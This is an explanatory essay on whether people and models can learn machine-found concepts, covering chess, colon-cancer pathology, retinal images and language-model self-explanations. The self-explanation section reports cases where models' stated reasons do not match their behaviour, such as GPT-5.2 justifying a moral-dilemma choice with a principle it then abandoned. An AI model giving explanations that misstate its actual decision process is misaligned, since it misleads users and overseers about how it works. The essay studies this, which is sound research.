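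Press and Golubev show a model four good and four bad positions, then test the features it proposes on 24 new ones, divided equally between good positions, bad positions and nearby negatives. One feature in their examples, a black pawn on d6, separates the good positions from the ordinary bad ones but is also present in a nearby negative, so it is a shortcut that has little to do with why one side is better. A feature's score is its lowest accuracy on any of the three groups, so a feature that is always present scores zero. When the researchers simply asked eight language models for features, the average scores ranged from 3 to 17 percent. With a method that first collects features that occur more often in winning positions, they ranged from 17 to 30 percent.

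The grandmasters' test could have used the same idea by pairing each prototype with a similar position in which AlphaZero plays the natural move. A player who had learned the concept would do well on both, while one who had only learned to expect surprising moves would get the added positions wrong.

Press and Golubev asked 15 titled players, without teaching them anything first, which of two explanations better accounted for one side's advantage. They chose the higher-scoring explanation 61 percent of the time, with a confidence interval of 50 to 72 percent, so their opinions were at best loosely related to how well the explanations held up in new positions. The grandmasters' comments in the AlphaZero study, such as "clever" and "something new", deserve the same caution.

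### AlphaZero's move as the right answer

The grandmasters' answers were scored against AlphaZero's moves, so this was a teacher-scored test. According to *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, a grandmaster who chose the right move for the wrong reasons got no credit. This guards against lucky guesses, but it requires the marker to judge the player's reasoning. A marker who knew which answers came after the lesson might unintentionally mark them more generously.

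Scoring a test by the teacher's own answers is less worrying in chess than it was for the foragers and their mushrooms. AlphaZero's playing strength is good evidence that its moves are usually sound, so a grandmaster who learns to find more of them is probably learning better chess. But some positions have several good moves, and a player who picked a different one from AlphaZero's would lose the point. Schut and colleagues also note that AlphaZero aims for the best possible play, while human players may choose moves that exploit an opponent's limited skill, time or energy. Such a move could be sensible in a tournament and still count as a mistake on this test.

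AlphaZero's victories show that it plays well, but not that a particular concept vector captures one of the reasons. The machine rehearsal does not settle this, because the researchers also scored it against AlphaZero's moves. They could instead have the grandmasters play on from the test positions against a strong opponent, before and after the lesson, and compare the results. Whether the grandmasters found AlphaZero's exact move would then matter less.

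### Work since the study

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication with human players. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the search for concepts to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, also by comparing chosen and rejected lines. Using an open-source program matters for replication because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary. The paper adds automated checks of whether the features it finds are relevant.

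Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different kind of network that plays at grandmaster level without search. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper ones. This fits the decision to look for unfamiliar concepts in AlphaZero's late layers, although a layer where human concepts are hard to detect may not contain anything people could learn.

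Lomasov and colleagues report that the same network has an Elo rating of 2750 in ordinary chess but plays closer to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. A concept from such a network might work well in familiar positions and fail in unfamiliar ones, and held-out puzzles drawn from ordinary games would not reveal the failure.

Evidence from Go also suggests that professionals change how they play after exposure to strong programs. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) used professional games from 1980 to 2026 to measure how much the fate of stones in one part of the board depends on what happens elsewhere. This interdependence was higher after AlphaGo beat a top professional in 2016, and closer to the level in games between strong programs.

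Unlike the four grandmasters, these players were not tested on new positions, and nobody knows what each of them studied. Their style could have moved toward the programs' because they understood the programs' ideas, because they copied popular moves, or for reasons unrelated to AI. The rise also began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo's victory. Cerioli and colleagues point out that earlier Go programs were improving at that time, but those programs were still weaker than the best professionals.

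## A colon-cancer feature taught to pathologists

Schut and colleagues marked the grandmasters' answers against AlphaZero's own moves. In colon cancer, researchers could mark answers against how long each patient lived, which did not depend on the AI teacher. A model developed by Google Health and the Medical University of Graz led them to a pattern in tumour tissue that goes with early death. Two pathologists, doctors who diagnose disease by examining tissue, then learned the pattern and looked for it in the tumours of patients at an Italian hospital. Wulczyn and Liu (2023), in *Learning from deep learning*, call this the first demonstration, to their knowledge, that medical experts can learn new prognostic features (ones that help to forecast how a patient will fare) from machine learning.

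### From survival times to a visible feature

Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, developed their survival model on 3,652 cases from Graz, Austria. All the patients had stage II cancer, which has not reached the lymph nodes, or stage III, which has. Patients at the same stage can fare very differently, so a better forecast would help doctors decide which stage II patients need chemotherapy after surgery and how much to give stage III patients.

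Nobody told the model which features to look for. It took small square patches from the tumour area of a patient's slides and combined them into one risk score, *f*(*X*), where *X* stands for the slides. During training, the researchers adjusted the model to make this product as large as possible:

```
∏ᵢ  e^f(Xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^f(Xⱼ)
```

The product has one fraction for each patient *i* who died of the cancer. The denominator is a sum over that patient and everyone else still under observation when patient *i* died. Each fraction is the model's probability that patient *i* would be the next to die. Suppose three patients have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The fraction is 0.67 if the first one dies next, but only 0.09 if the third one does. The product is therefore largest when the patients who die early have the high scores.

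The researchers then tested the model on two groups of patients kept out of training, one of 1,239 and one of 738. Given one patient who died of the cancer within five years and one who did not, the model gave the first patient the higher score about 70 percent of the time in one group and 69 percent in the other. Guessing would give 50 percent.

Facts that doctors already record, such as the depth of the tumour and its spread to lymph nodes, explained only 18 percent of the variation in the model's scores. To find out what else the model was using, the researchers sorted tumour patches into 200 groups with a second network, which had been trained on ordinary photographs to judge whether two images look alike. Together, the shares of the 200 groups in each patient's tumour explained 73 to 80 percent of the variation.

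Patches in one group had an average risk score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next-highest group. Patches that showed tumour cells invading blood or lymph vessels, a danger sign pathologists already knew, averaged 1.03. The group's typical patches contained small clusters of abnormal tumour cells beside fat, and the researchers named the pattern the *tumour adipose feature*. Ranking patients by the amount of this feature in their tumours worked almost as well as using the full model, getting 66 and 68 percent of such pairs right.

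The feature predicted survival even among tumours in the same depth category, so it seems to add information beyond depth, which doctors already record. Depth had to be ruled out because fat lies beyond the muscle of the bowel wall, so a tumour that touches fat may simply be a deep one. The researchers had picked the feature after looking at these same patients, so they still needed to test it on others.

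The feature also differs somewhat from what the survival model computes. An image-similarity network that was not trained on cancer set the boundaries of the group, and the survival model only supplied the scores that drew attention to it. The feature taught to pathologists is therefore a product of the whole procedure.

### Five learners and the algorithm's labels

Before anyone tried the feature on new patients, Wulczyn and colleagues checked whether people could recognise it. Two anatomic pathologists and three colleagues from outside that specialty studied 50 patches from the feature's group, half of them the most typical and half chosen at random. They then practised on 50 more patches and saw the correct labels afterward. The test used 200 new patches, 100 of them from the group.

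The two pathologists labelled 87.0 and 90.5 percent of the patches correctly, and the other three participants scored between 90.0 and 95.5 percent. The answer key was the clustering algorithm's labels, so the scores measure agreement with the algorithm. They show that people can learn to sort patches much as the algorithm does after seeing only 100 examples.

The test was easy in some ways. All five learners were co-authors of the study and may already have known the feature before the lesson, and there was no baseline. The researchers drew the 100 other patches at random from the rest of the tumours, and many probably contained little fat. A learner who had only picked up "look for fat" could have done quite well. Patches with plenty of fat but without the feature would have exposed this kind of mistake, as the nearby negatives did in Press and Golubev's chess work.

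The pathologists may have scored lower because they correctly rejected some of the algorithm's patches, rather than because they learned less. The algorithm groups patches by how they look, and some patches in the group turned out to contain inflamed tissue or nerve cells that only resemble a tumour. A pathologist who rejected one of these would lose a point.

### 258 patients in Monza

In 2023, L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues reported the outcome-scored test in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*. The learners were two of the authors, pathologists with 8 and 12 years of experience in diseases of the digestive tract. They studied and discussed the example patches from Graz, looked at more images of the feature at different magnifications, and scored some archived cases together to agree on how to apply it.

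The pathologists then scored 258 consecutive stage II or III colon cancers from a hospital in Monza, Italy. Each worked alone, using an ordinary microscope and the original glass slides, without knowing the patients' outcomes. They recorded the feature as absent, present in one area, present in several areas, or widespread. When their scores differed, they reviewed the case together and agreed on one.

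The two pathologists gave the same one of the four scores in 72 percent of cases. On the simpler question of whether the feature was widespread or not, they agreed in 90 percent. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, because most tumours do not have the widespread feature and two people who usually say "no" will often agree. The statistic *kappa* corrects for this:

```
κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
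```

If each pathologist calls a fifth of the cases widespread at random, they will agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68 percent of them. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, so agreement of 90 percent gives a kappa of 0.22 / 0.32, or 0.69, as L'Imperio and colleagues report. Pathologists often agree less on features they have used for years. L'Imperio and colleagues cite kappas of 0.23 to 0.28 for vessel invasion on ordinary slides.

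A good kappa shows that the two learners shared a concept, but not that it was the teacher's. They had discussed the examples and practised together, so they could have settled on a slightly different idea that both applied consistently. The study reports no comparison between their scores and the algorithm's on the Monza slides.

### The feature and survival

The *hazard* is the rate at which patients die at a given time, among those still alive. A *hazard ratio* compares that rate in two groups. In the main analysis, the researchers counted the feature as present if it was widespread or appeared in several areas, and fitted this formula:

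```
hazard(t) = h₀(t) × 1.55^F × 1.47^S
```

Here *h*₀(*t*) is the hazard for a stage II patient without the feature. *F* is 1 if the tumour has the feature and 0 otherwise, and *S* is 1 for stage III and 0 for stage II. At any given time, patients with the feature die at 1.55 times the rate of patients at the same stage without it. Being at stage III rather than stage II multiplies the hazard by 1.47, so the feature made about as much difference to overall survival as stage did. A stage III patient with the feature has 1.55 × 1.47, or about 2.3, times the hazard of a stage II patient without it.

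The results for each amount of the feature, with 95 percent confidence intervals, were:

| Amount of the feature | Patients | Hazard ratio, death from any cause | Hazard ratio, death from the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several areas or widespread, against one area or none | 94 | 1.55 (1.07–2.25) | 1.86 (0.95–3.62) |
| One area, against none | 26 | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) | 0.62 (0.14–2.73) |
| Several areas, against none | 31 | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) | 0.79 (0.23–2.74) |
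| Widespread, against none | 63 | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |

A hazard ratio of 1 means no difference. The confidence interval for the main overall survival result excludes 1, but the interval for death from the cancer does not. The estimate for death from the cancer is larger, but it is based on only 36 deaths, compared with 123 from any cause. The researchers also planned the study's size to detect a hazard ratio of 2.5, and a smaller effect is harder to detect.

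The feature carried a clear extra risk only when it was widespread. Patients with the feature in several areas died at the same estimated rate as those without it, so the 63 widespread cases account for the main result. The test therefore supported the concept but also narrowed it. Pathologists should apparently look for a lot of tumour growing beside fat, since a single patch is a weak sign of risk.

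That narrower concept needs to be confirmed separately. The intervals for the smaller amounts reach 1.78 and 1.84, so they do not exclude a risk as large as the 1.55 in the main result. L'Imperio and colleagues decided to analyse the amounts separately after seeing pilot data from 200 cases. If some of those cases were also among the 258, the result is less independent than it looks. The researchers also say the scoring categories need more work.

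Four years after the start, 34 of the 63 patients with the widespread feature had died (54 percent), compared with 60 of the other 195 (31 percent). But only 13 of the 34 deaths and 17 of the 60 were recorded as cancer deaths. The remaining deaths were also more common among patients with the widespread feature (33 percent of patients, compared with 22 percent).

L'Imperio and colleagues note that their records may miss cancer deaths, because they counted a death as a cancer death only if a report mentioned spread or progression at around that time. This could explain the pattern. The feature may also partly pick out patients in worse general health. Age does not fully explain the feature's link to overall survival, because the hazard ratio was still 1.79 after adjusting for age, sex, stage, tumour grade and several other variables.

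### The missing comparison group

Nobody who hadn't been taught the feature scored the same slides. The adjustments show that the feature adds information beyond the patients' files, but not that it adds anything to an experienced pathologist's impression of a tumour. The two pathologists could see the whole slide, so if a tumour looked aggressive to them for reasons they already knew, they may have been quicker to call its fat involvement widespread. Not knowing the outcome would not prevent this, and adjusting for the recorded grade would remove only part of it.

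One remedy would be to have other, equally experienced pathologists rate each tumour's danger from the same slides before they hear about the feature. Another would be to give a second group the sentence "look for tumour cells near fat" but no example patches. If this group's scores predicted survival as well as the scores of pathologists who had seen the patches, that sentence would be the useful part of the lesson.

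The survival figures also reflect the joint judgments of two pathologists, because they resolved their disagreements before the analysis. Two is a small number of learners. Google paid for part of the work and several of the model's developers were authors, although L'Imperio and colleagues state that the Google authors did not have access to the complete data.

An association with survival does not explain why patients with the feature fare worse. Wulczyn and colleagues raise several possibilities. Fat cells may feed the tumour or help it spread. A ragged tumour edge, which pathologists already regard as a bad sign, may bring more tumour cells into contact with fat. Obesity might affect both the tissue and the patient's chances of survival. The Monza study was not designed to distinguish between these explanations. A forecast can be useful even if the mechanism is unknown, but doctors need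 to understand the mechanism to know when the feature will stop working.

### A similar marker found by people

In 2021, the same year Wulczyn and colleagues described their feature, pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, published a marker called SARIFA ("Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas"), which they had found by looking at tumours, without a model. A tumour is SARIFA-positive if, at its advancing edge, a tumour gland or a group of at least five tumour cells touches fat cells, with no inflammation or scar-like tissue between them.

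Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) compared the tumour adipose feature with SARIFA in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*. Their team included people from both projects. They found SARIFA in 66.9 percent of the 175 patches that the algorithm had assigned to the feature. It was present in all 25 of the most typical patches and in none of the 125 patches that the algorithm had placed in other groups.

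SARIFA was present in 63 of the 100 test patches with the feature and in none of the 100 without it. Someone who applied only the SARIFA definition, without having had the lesson, would have scored 163 out of 200, or 81.5 percent. The five learners in the first test scored at least 87 percent, so they had probably learned something broader than direct contact with fat.

Tumour cells that are close to fat but don't touch it may not affect survival. Reitsam and colleagues reviewed 138 SARIFA-negative tumours from a public American collection and judged that 45 had such cells. These patients did not have significantly shorter survival than the other 93. Overall survival did trend in that direction (*p* = 0.22), and with so few patients the comparison could easily have missed a modest effect. The reviewers also had no fixed definition of "close". Still, the result suggests a second way to narrow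 the concept, from tumour near fat to tumour touching fat.

The two ways of narrowing the feature, by amount and by contact, do not fully agree. One point of contact is enough to make a tumour SARIFA-positive, but in Monza a single area of the machine's feature carried no clear extra risk. Most of those single areas may have lacked direct contact, or the Monza sample may have been too small to show the risk. Scoring the same tumours for both amount and contact would help settle this.

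There is more evidence for SARIFA than for the machine's feature. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* (Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis of results from eight groups of patients. After adjustment for other risk factors, SARIFA-positive patients had a hazard ratio of 1.77 for death from the cancer (1.55 to 2.01) and 1.53 for death from any cause (1.39 to 1.68). All of the studies were retrospective, and two of the paper's four authors had worked on SARIFA from early on.

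### How much the agreement counts for

When people and a machine find nearly the same feature by different methods, that is evidence that the feature is real. A model can learn a shortcut, such as how one hospital stains its slides, that predicts survival only in its own data. A pathologist in another country who is thinking about how tumours grow is unlikely to propose the same artefact as a marker. The match also involved the group with the highest risk score among the 200 groups, which makes it much stronger evidence than a match with just any group.

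How strongly the match suggests that the machine's feature is real depends on how likely a match would be if the feature were an artefact. Suppose, for illustration, that pathologists would propose a matching marker 20 percent of the time if the feature is real and 4 percent of the time if it is an artefact. The match then multiplies the odds that the feature is real by five. But 4 percent may be too low, because a chance match is more likely when people have proposed many markers or when a loose resemblance counts. Pathologists have proposed quite a few markers for this cancer, and a third of the machine's patches do not meet the SARIFA definition.

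The routes were not completely separate either, because both groups were looking at the same kind of stained slide for something that goes with survival. If obesity, say, caused both the contact with fat and the early deaths, it would mislead the pathologists and the model in the same way. Their agreement is therefore good evidence against a quirk of the model but weak evidence against a common cause. The 2024 comparison also mentions models that relied on different features. One model's predictions depended mainly on connective tissue, and in another the amount of fat mattered but its contact with the tumour did not.

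This kind of support helps show that the concept is real, but not that the Monza pathologists understood it. It is also hard to get for the concepts that most need it. Pathologists found SARIFA without help, so the machine's feature was one that people could find without AI. If people would never have found a concept on their own, there will be no human discovery to compare it with.

### Sex differences in the retina

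A study of eye photographs has a baseline and many more learners than the cancer study. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to tell men from women using photographs of the retina, which ophthalmologists could not do. The skill has little medical use because a patient's sex is already on file, but that record also gave the researchers the correct answers immediately, whereas the cancer study needed years of follow-up.

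The researchers studied images showing which parts of a photograph affected the network's answer and wrote down what they thought the network was using. *Leveraging AI to accelerate scientific discoveries* (2023), a conference abstract on the same work, reports 14 hypotheses about the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. They explored these hypotheses on one set of photographs and confirmed the promising ones on another.

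The second set matters because some false hypotheses will pass a single test. If all 14 were false and each had a 5 percent chance of passing, at least one would pass about half the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one would pass on both sets is only about 3 percent. In the cancer work, the Monza patients served as the second set.

Delavari and colleagues then taught the features to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, they identified patients' sex no better than chance or a group of 31 non-experts. Afterward their scores were much higher (*d* = 2.63). This was an outcome-scored test because the correct answer was the patient's actual sex, and the baseline shows that the doctors did not already have the skill.

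The non-experts were also taught, so the study had no untaught control group. They improved too, according to *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference*, from DMCBH, the brain-research centre where the study's lead researcher works. Some of the gain in both groups may have come from practice with the photographs. A third group that saw photographs labelled by sex, with no mention of the features, would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of learning the features, much as the data-only group did in the logic trials.

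In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, people assessed features such as the colour around the optic disc and the angle of an artery, and a statistical formula combined their assessments to classify the patient's sex with 77.9 percent accuracy. This result shows that features a person can see contain information about sex, but not that a person could weigh them well enough to classify the patient, as the ophthalmologists had to do.

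### Medical work since 2023

Later studies that teach doctors a machine-found feature and then test them on new patients are hard to find. The nearest examples cover only part of this process. In *Deep Learning–Based Clustering of OCT Images for Biomarker Discovery* (2024), a model grouped scans from people with age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the retina. Two teams of specialists independently described what the scans in each group had in common. If their descriptions match, the scans in that group probably share something doctors can recognize, which would be useful to check before teaching it. The Monza pathologists discussed their examples together, so their agreement is weaker evidence that doctors can recognize the feature.

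In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (2025), six ophthalmologists looked for diabetic eye disease, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and then with boxes marking the regions behind the prediction. The boxes stayed on the screen while the doctors worked, so a higher score shows that the model is a helpful assistant. Testing whether the doctors learned from the boxes would require removing them.

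*HistoNav* (2026) relies entirely on a model to score slides from patients with colorectal cancer. Across 2,095 patients, those the model rated high-risk had 4.6 times the hazard of death from the cancer of those it rated low-risk. That figure is not comparable with the 2.29 for the widespread feature in Monza, because it leaves out the patients between the two extremes. But a hospital that can run such a model may see little clinical reason to teach its pathologists part of what the model uses, except to let them check the model's work.

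## Language models explaining their own behaviour

Anyone can ask a language model to explain its choices in plain English, whereas AlphaZero could not explain its moves to the grandmasters, and researchers had to name the tumour feature themselves. Researchers call the language model's reply a *self-explanation*. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching the model's actual decision process.

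Several studies have tested whether explanations help people or other models predict what a model will do. They check the predictions against the model's own outputs, so these tests are all teacher-scored.

### New inputs and altered inputs

In *forward prediction*, the learner studies some of a model's past decisions and then predicts its output for a new input. In *counterfactual prediction*, the learner sees one input and the model's output, then predicts the output for an altered version of that input.

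In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) used both kinds of test with a small neural network that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The network labelled one review, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two," as positive, though most people would call it negative. In a forward test, a learner would see this review for the first time, without the network's label, and have to predict that label. They might correctly predict "positive" if earlier examples had shown that the network gives a lot of weight to words like "funny".

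In the counterfactual test, learners knew that the network had labelled one review positive and had to predict its label for an altered version, "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two." Three of six predictions were right before the learners saw an explanation, and five of six afterward. One explanation gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights and "sucks" a smaller negative one. The altered review keeps both positive words and replaces "sucks" with a similar word, so the label should stay positive, and it did.

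An explanation can be accurate without helping learners predict new cases. For a review that began "A bittersweet film", one explanation was the word "bittersweet", meaning that reviews containing it usually get a positive label. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", so the explanation no longer applied. After seeing various explanations of the original label, learners got only 7 of 13 predictions right.

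Forward prediction is closer to the tests in chess and pathology, because the learner must apply the lesson to a new case. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants struggled to remember what they had learned. In counterfactual prediction the learner can still see the explanation, but the test covers only cases that resemble the one explained.

### Early experiments with people

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates and collected 2,166 predictions. The students predicted the outputs of the film-review network and of a second network that used census data to classify people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. Each student made predictions without explanations, then predicted the same cases again with one of five kinds of explanation.

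The film-review network was right about 81 percent of the time, so on an ordinary sample of reviews, a student could have scored about 81 percent by ignoring the network and always giving the true label. Hase and Bansal prevented this by choosing equal numbers of cases that the network got right and wrong, which lowered the score for that strategy to 50 percent.

Only two of the 20 comparisons found a significant benefit from explanations, and chance alone would produce about one significant result. LIME, which approximates a model's behaviour near one input with a simple weighted sum, raised accuracy on the census data by 11 percentage points (*p* = 0.014). Explanations that showed a similar known case raised accuracy in counterfactual prediction by 9.5 points (*p* = 0.032). The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict whether they would answer correctly, and later studies of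 self-reported understanding found something similar.

Even the two gains, which Hase and Bansal attribute to the explanations, might have come from the students seeing the same material a second time. No control group repeated the task without explanations.

### People and models on the same questions

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave a counterfactual test to people and to language models. In the human experiment, GPT-4 was the teacher and answered yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge. Learners saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer an altered version of the question, first without its explanation and then with it.

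One question was whether you could replace the pins in a bowling alley with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars. GPT-4 answered no, explaining that Oscars have a different shape, weight and purpose from pins and would probably get damaged. The altered question supposed that someone had modified the Oscars to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins. This removes the differences in shape and weight but leaves the other two reasons, so a learner could reasonably predict either answer.

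The human learners were 28 university students who volunteered. The test had 50 questions, each with seven altered versions. Three of the versions were follow-up questions that language models wrote freely, and the other four were made with set types of edit, such as changing "all" to "some" or adding a relevant fact.

People's accuracy rose from 61.4 percent without explanations to 63.4 percent with them, a gain of seven correct predictions on 350 altered questions. That gain could easily be chance. If the predictions were independent, a sign test would find it significant only if at most one prediction had gone from right to wrong, and Hong and Roth describe cases in which a persuasive but irrelevant detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. The explanations also made people much more confident, raising their average rating from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

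When the altered question assumed something false, as with the modified Oscars, people predicted GPT-4's answer correctly 36 percent of the time without its explanations and 40 percent with them, both below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. People seem to have shared a wrong expectation about GPT-4, and its explanations mostly failed to correct it.

Hong and Roth also gave the test to GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1 as stand-ins for human learners. Explanations raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and GPT-4.1's by about 15. But the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people had to choose yes or no.

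This difference inflates the models' gains. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was given GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning, its accuracy on the altered questions that GPT-4 had written rose from 48 to 81 percent, but it also attempted 91 percent of them instead of 57 percent. On the questions it attempted, its accuracy rose only from 84 to 88 percent. Replacing each refusal with a coin toss would give an accuracy of about 69 percent before and 85 percent after, a gain of 16 points instead of 33. The same correction cuts GPT-4.1's gain on these questions from 15 points to 7.

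The models still seem to have benefited more than people did. On questions that both answered, a model's prediction matched the human one only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected from random guessing.

### Learning about the model or about the task

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a much larger test with models as the only learners. They collected self-explanations from 18 language models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Five models, including some of the 18, made the predictions. The 7,000 pairs of cases came mostly from real records. In one task, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease, and the learner predicts that model's judgment of a second patient who differs in at most two features. If the patients differ only in age and the model changes its answer, a good explanation of the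 first answer should have mentioned age.

A learner that already predicts well has little room to improve, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

```
normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without)
                  / (1 − accuracy without)
```

If the explanations raise accuracy from 80 to 86 percent, the normalised gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30 percent, which is the share of errors they removed.

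Self-explanations raised prediction accuracy for all 18 models, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11 to 37 percent. But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations led all five learners to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight ahead and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women. Its explanation was that the numbers were equal and that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved and killed the men, although anyone who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would continue straight ahead.

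Mayne and colleagues also replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the normalised gain was 35.9 percent with their own explanations and 31.7 percent with the replacements. The models' own explanations were better in all five families, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

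That may be right, but the replacements were 88 to 95 percent as useful, so most of the help came from something another capable model could provide, such as sensible reasoning about heart disease. A learner can get better at predicting a model by learning to do its task, without learning much about that particular model.

The correct answers are also less stable than in chess or pathology. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that the same model can give different answers to the same input on different runs, with different explanations. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect for two models by asking them the same questions many times. A learner who always predicted the model's most likely answer would have reached a normalised gain of 78 percent for one model and 91 percent for the other. The actual gains were about 35 percent, so inconsistency explains only a minority of the errors.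 A tester could reduce the problem by asking the teacher each question several times and leaving out cases where its answer keeps changing.

### Which explanations help

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026), Hong and Roth compared several types of explanation on 1,204 pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair were about the same passage of text, and some questions could not be answered from it. Three fairly small language models answered the questions, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to the second question in each pair. The table shows how much each type of explanation of the first answer raised the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's second answer.

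| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before answering | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The sentence in the passage that most influenced the answer | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The model's justification after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The same influential evidence, rewritten by a language model in fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The single most influential word or phrase | −1.1 to 0.6 |

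Quoting the influential sentence in a fixed template made the evidence much more useful than having a language model rewrite it, although the rewritten version was easier to read.

The advantage of step-by-step reasoning is harder to interpret, because the reasoning can give away the answer without revealing much about how the model works. In one of Hong and Roth's examples, the second question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the correct prediction is that the model will find no answer. The reasoning given to GPT-5 mini included the statement that the passage does not mention the office.

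Reasoning from one model also helped GPT-5 mini predict other models. Llama 3's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points when GPT-5 mini was predicting Llama 3, and by an average of 18.2 points when it was predicting the other two models. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task, with a smaller part specific to the model. Their conclusion agrees with the results of Mayne and colleagues.

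The ranking of explanations may not hold on other tests. In Hong and Roth's January study, justifications given after the answer worked slightly better than step-by-step reasoning. The January questions depended on general knowledge, while the June questions depended on a passage. Reasoning that quotes the passage is likely to help with the next question about it.

Hong and Roth also tried a test that is closer to teaching. They trained small student models on a teacher's answers, some with the teacher's explanations and some without, and then tested them on new questions without explanations. Only step-by-step reasoning improved the students consistently. For template-based explanations, how much an explanation helped when it was in view was a poor predictor of how much training on it helped.

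### Stand-in learners that ignore the lesson

Researchers use stand-in learners mainly because studies with people are expensive and hard to run on a large scale. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin et al., 2022) proposed a framework for evaluating explanations with human participants. A language model can take the same test thousands of times, which lets researchers compare many explanation methods.

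*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) examined whether stand-ins use the explanations. The study repeated and extended ConSim, an automated test that Poché and others published in 2025. The teachers were text classifiers. One sorted short biographies by profession, and others sorted film reviews, news stories or expressions of emotion. Four language models acted as learners. In the full version of the test, a learner saw 20 texts with a classifier's decisions and explanations, then predicted the classifier's decisions on 20 new texts.

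The researchers chose the texts so that the classifier was right on half and wrong on half, as Hase and Bansal had done. A stand-in that always gave the true label would therefore score 0.5 on average. Yet when the stand-ins saw only the task description and category names, without examples or explanations, they scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

A stand-in that agrees with the classifier on every text the classifier gets right scores 0.5. To reach 0.7, it must also agree on 40 percent of the texts the classifier gets wrong. The stand-in had no information about those errors, so it must have made many of them independently. Perhaps some texts mislead almost any reader, such as a surgeon's biography that reads like a physician's. Balancing right and wrong cases prevents a learner from succeeding just by knowing the true answers, but a learner can still succeed by happening to make the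 same mistakes as the teacher.

Explanations then added very little. For three of the four stand-ins, the most useful kind of explanation typically raised the score by one to three percentage points compared with the same test without it. The fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse with explanations. A stand-in's predictions for the same texts were 77 to 90 percent identical across versions of the test, including the version with no lesson.

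The quality of the explanation made little difference. One method described the category "dentist" with terms such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another gave only words that counted against the category, such as "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor". On the biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, both methods led to the same average score, 0.712.

Poché and colleagues suspect that the stand-ins mostly classified the texts themselves instead of predicting the classifier's answers. The clearest evidence comes from one set of film reviews. With no examples to study, every stand-in matched the reviews' true labels more than 90 percent of the time, but across all versions of the test, they matched the classifier only 45 to 53 percent of the time. Telling a stand-in to reproduce the classifier's decisions, even those it disagreed with, generally lowered its score. Explanations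 helped most with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where prior knowledge was less useful.

The stand-ins may have ignored the explanations, or the explanations may have contained little worth using. Either way, a high score was not evidence that the lesson had worked.

### Explanations that leak the answer

ConSim controls for prior knowledge by replacing category names with labels such as "Class_0" and "Class_1". A learner cannot answer "surgeon" just because a biography sounds like a surgeon's. It has to work out what the labels mean from the examples and explanations.

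Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another shortcut. They added a fake explanation method that only names the category, so the explanation for "Class_0" might be "surgeon". The explanation contains no information about how the classifier makes decisions, but it translates the label, so the learner can sort the biographies using its own knowledge.

When the category names were hidden, the fake method scored 0.022 higher on average than the best real method and 0.138 higher than having no explanations. When the names were visible, its lead over no explanations was only 0.002, so its advantage came almost entirely from revealing the names. The best real method's lead of about 0.116 over no explanations may have come largely from the same effect, since words like "Dentistry" and "teeth" identify a category almost as well as its name does. Hiding the names inside the explanations would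 not solve this, because synonyms and descriptions would still give them away.

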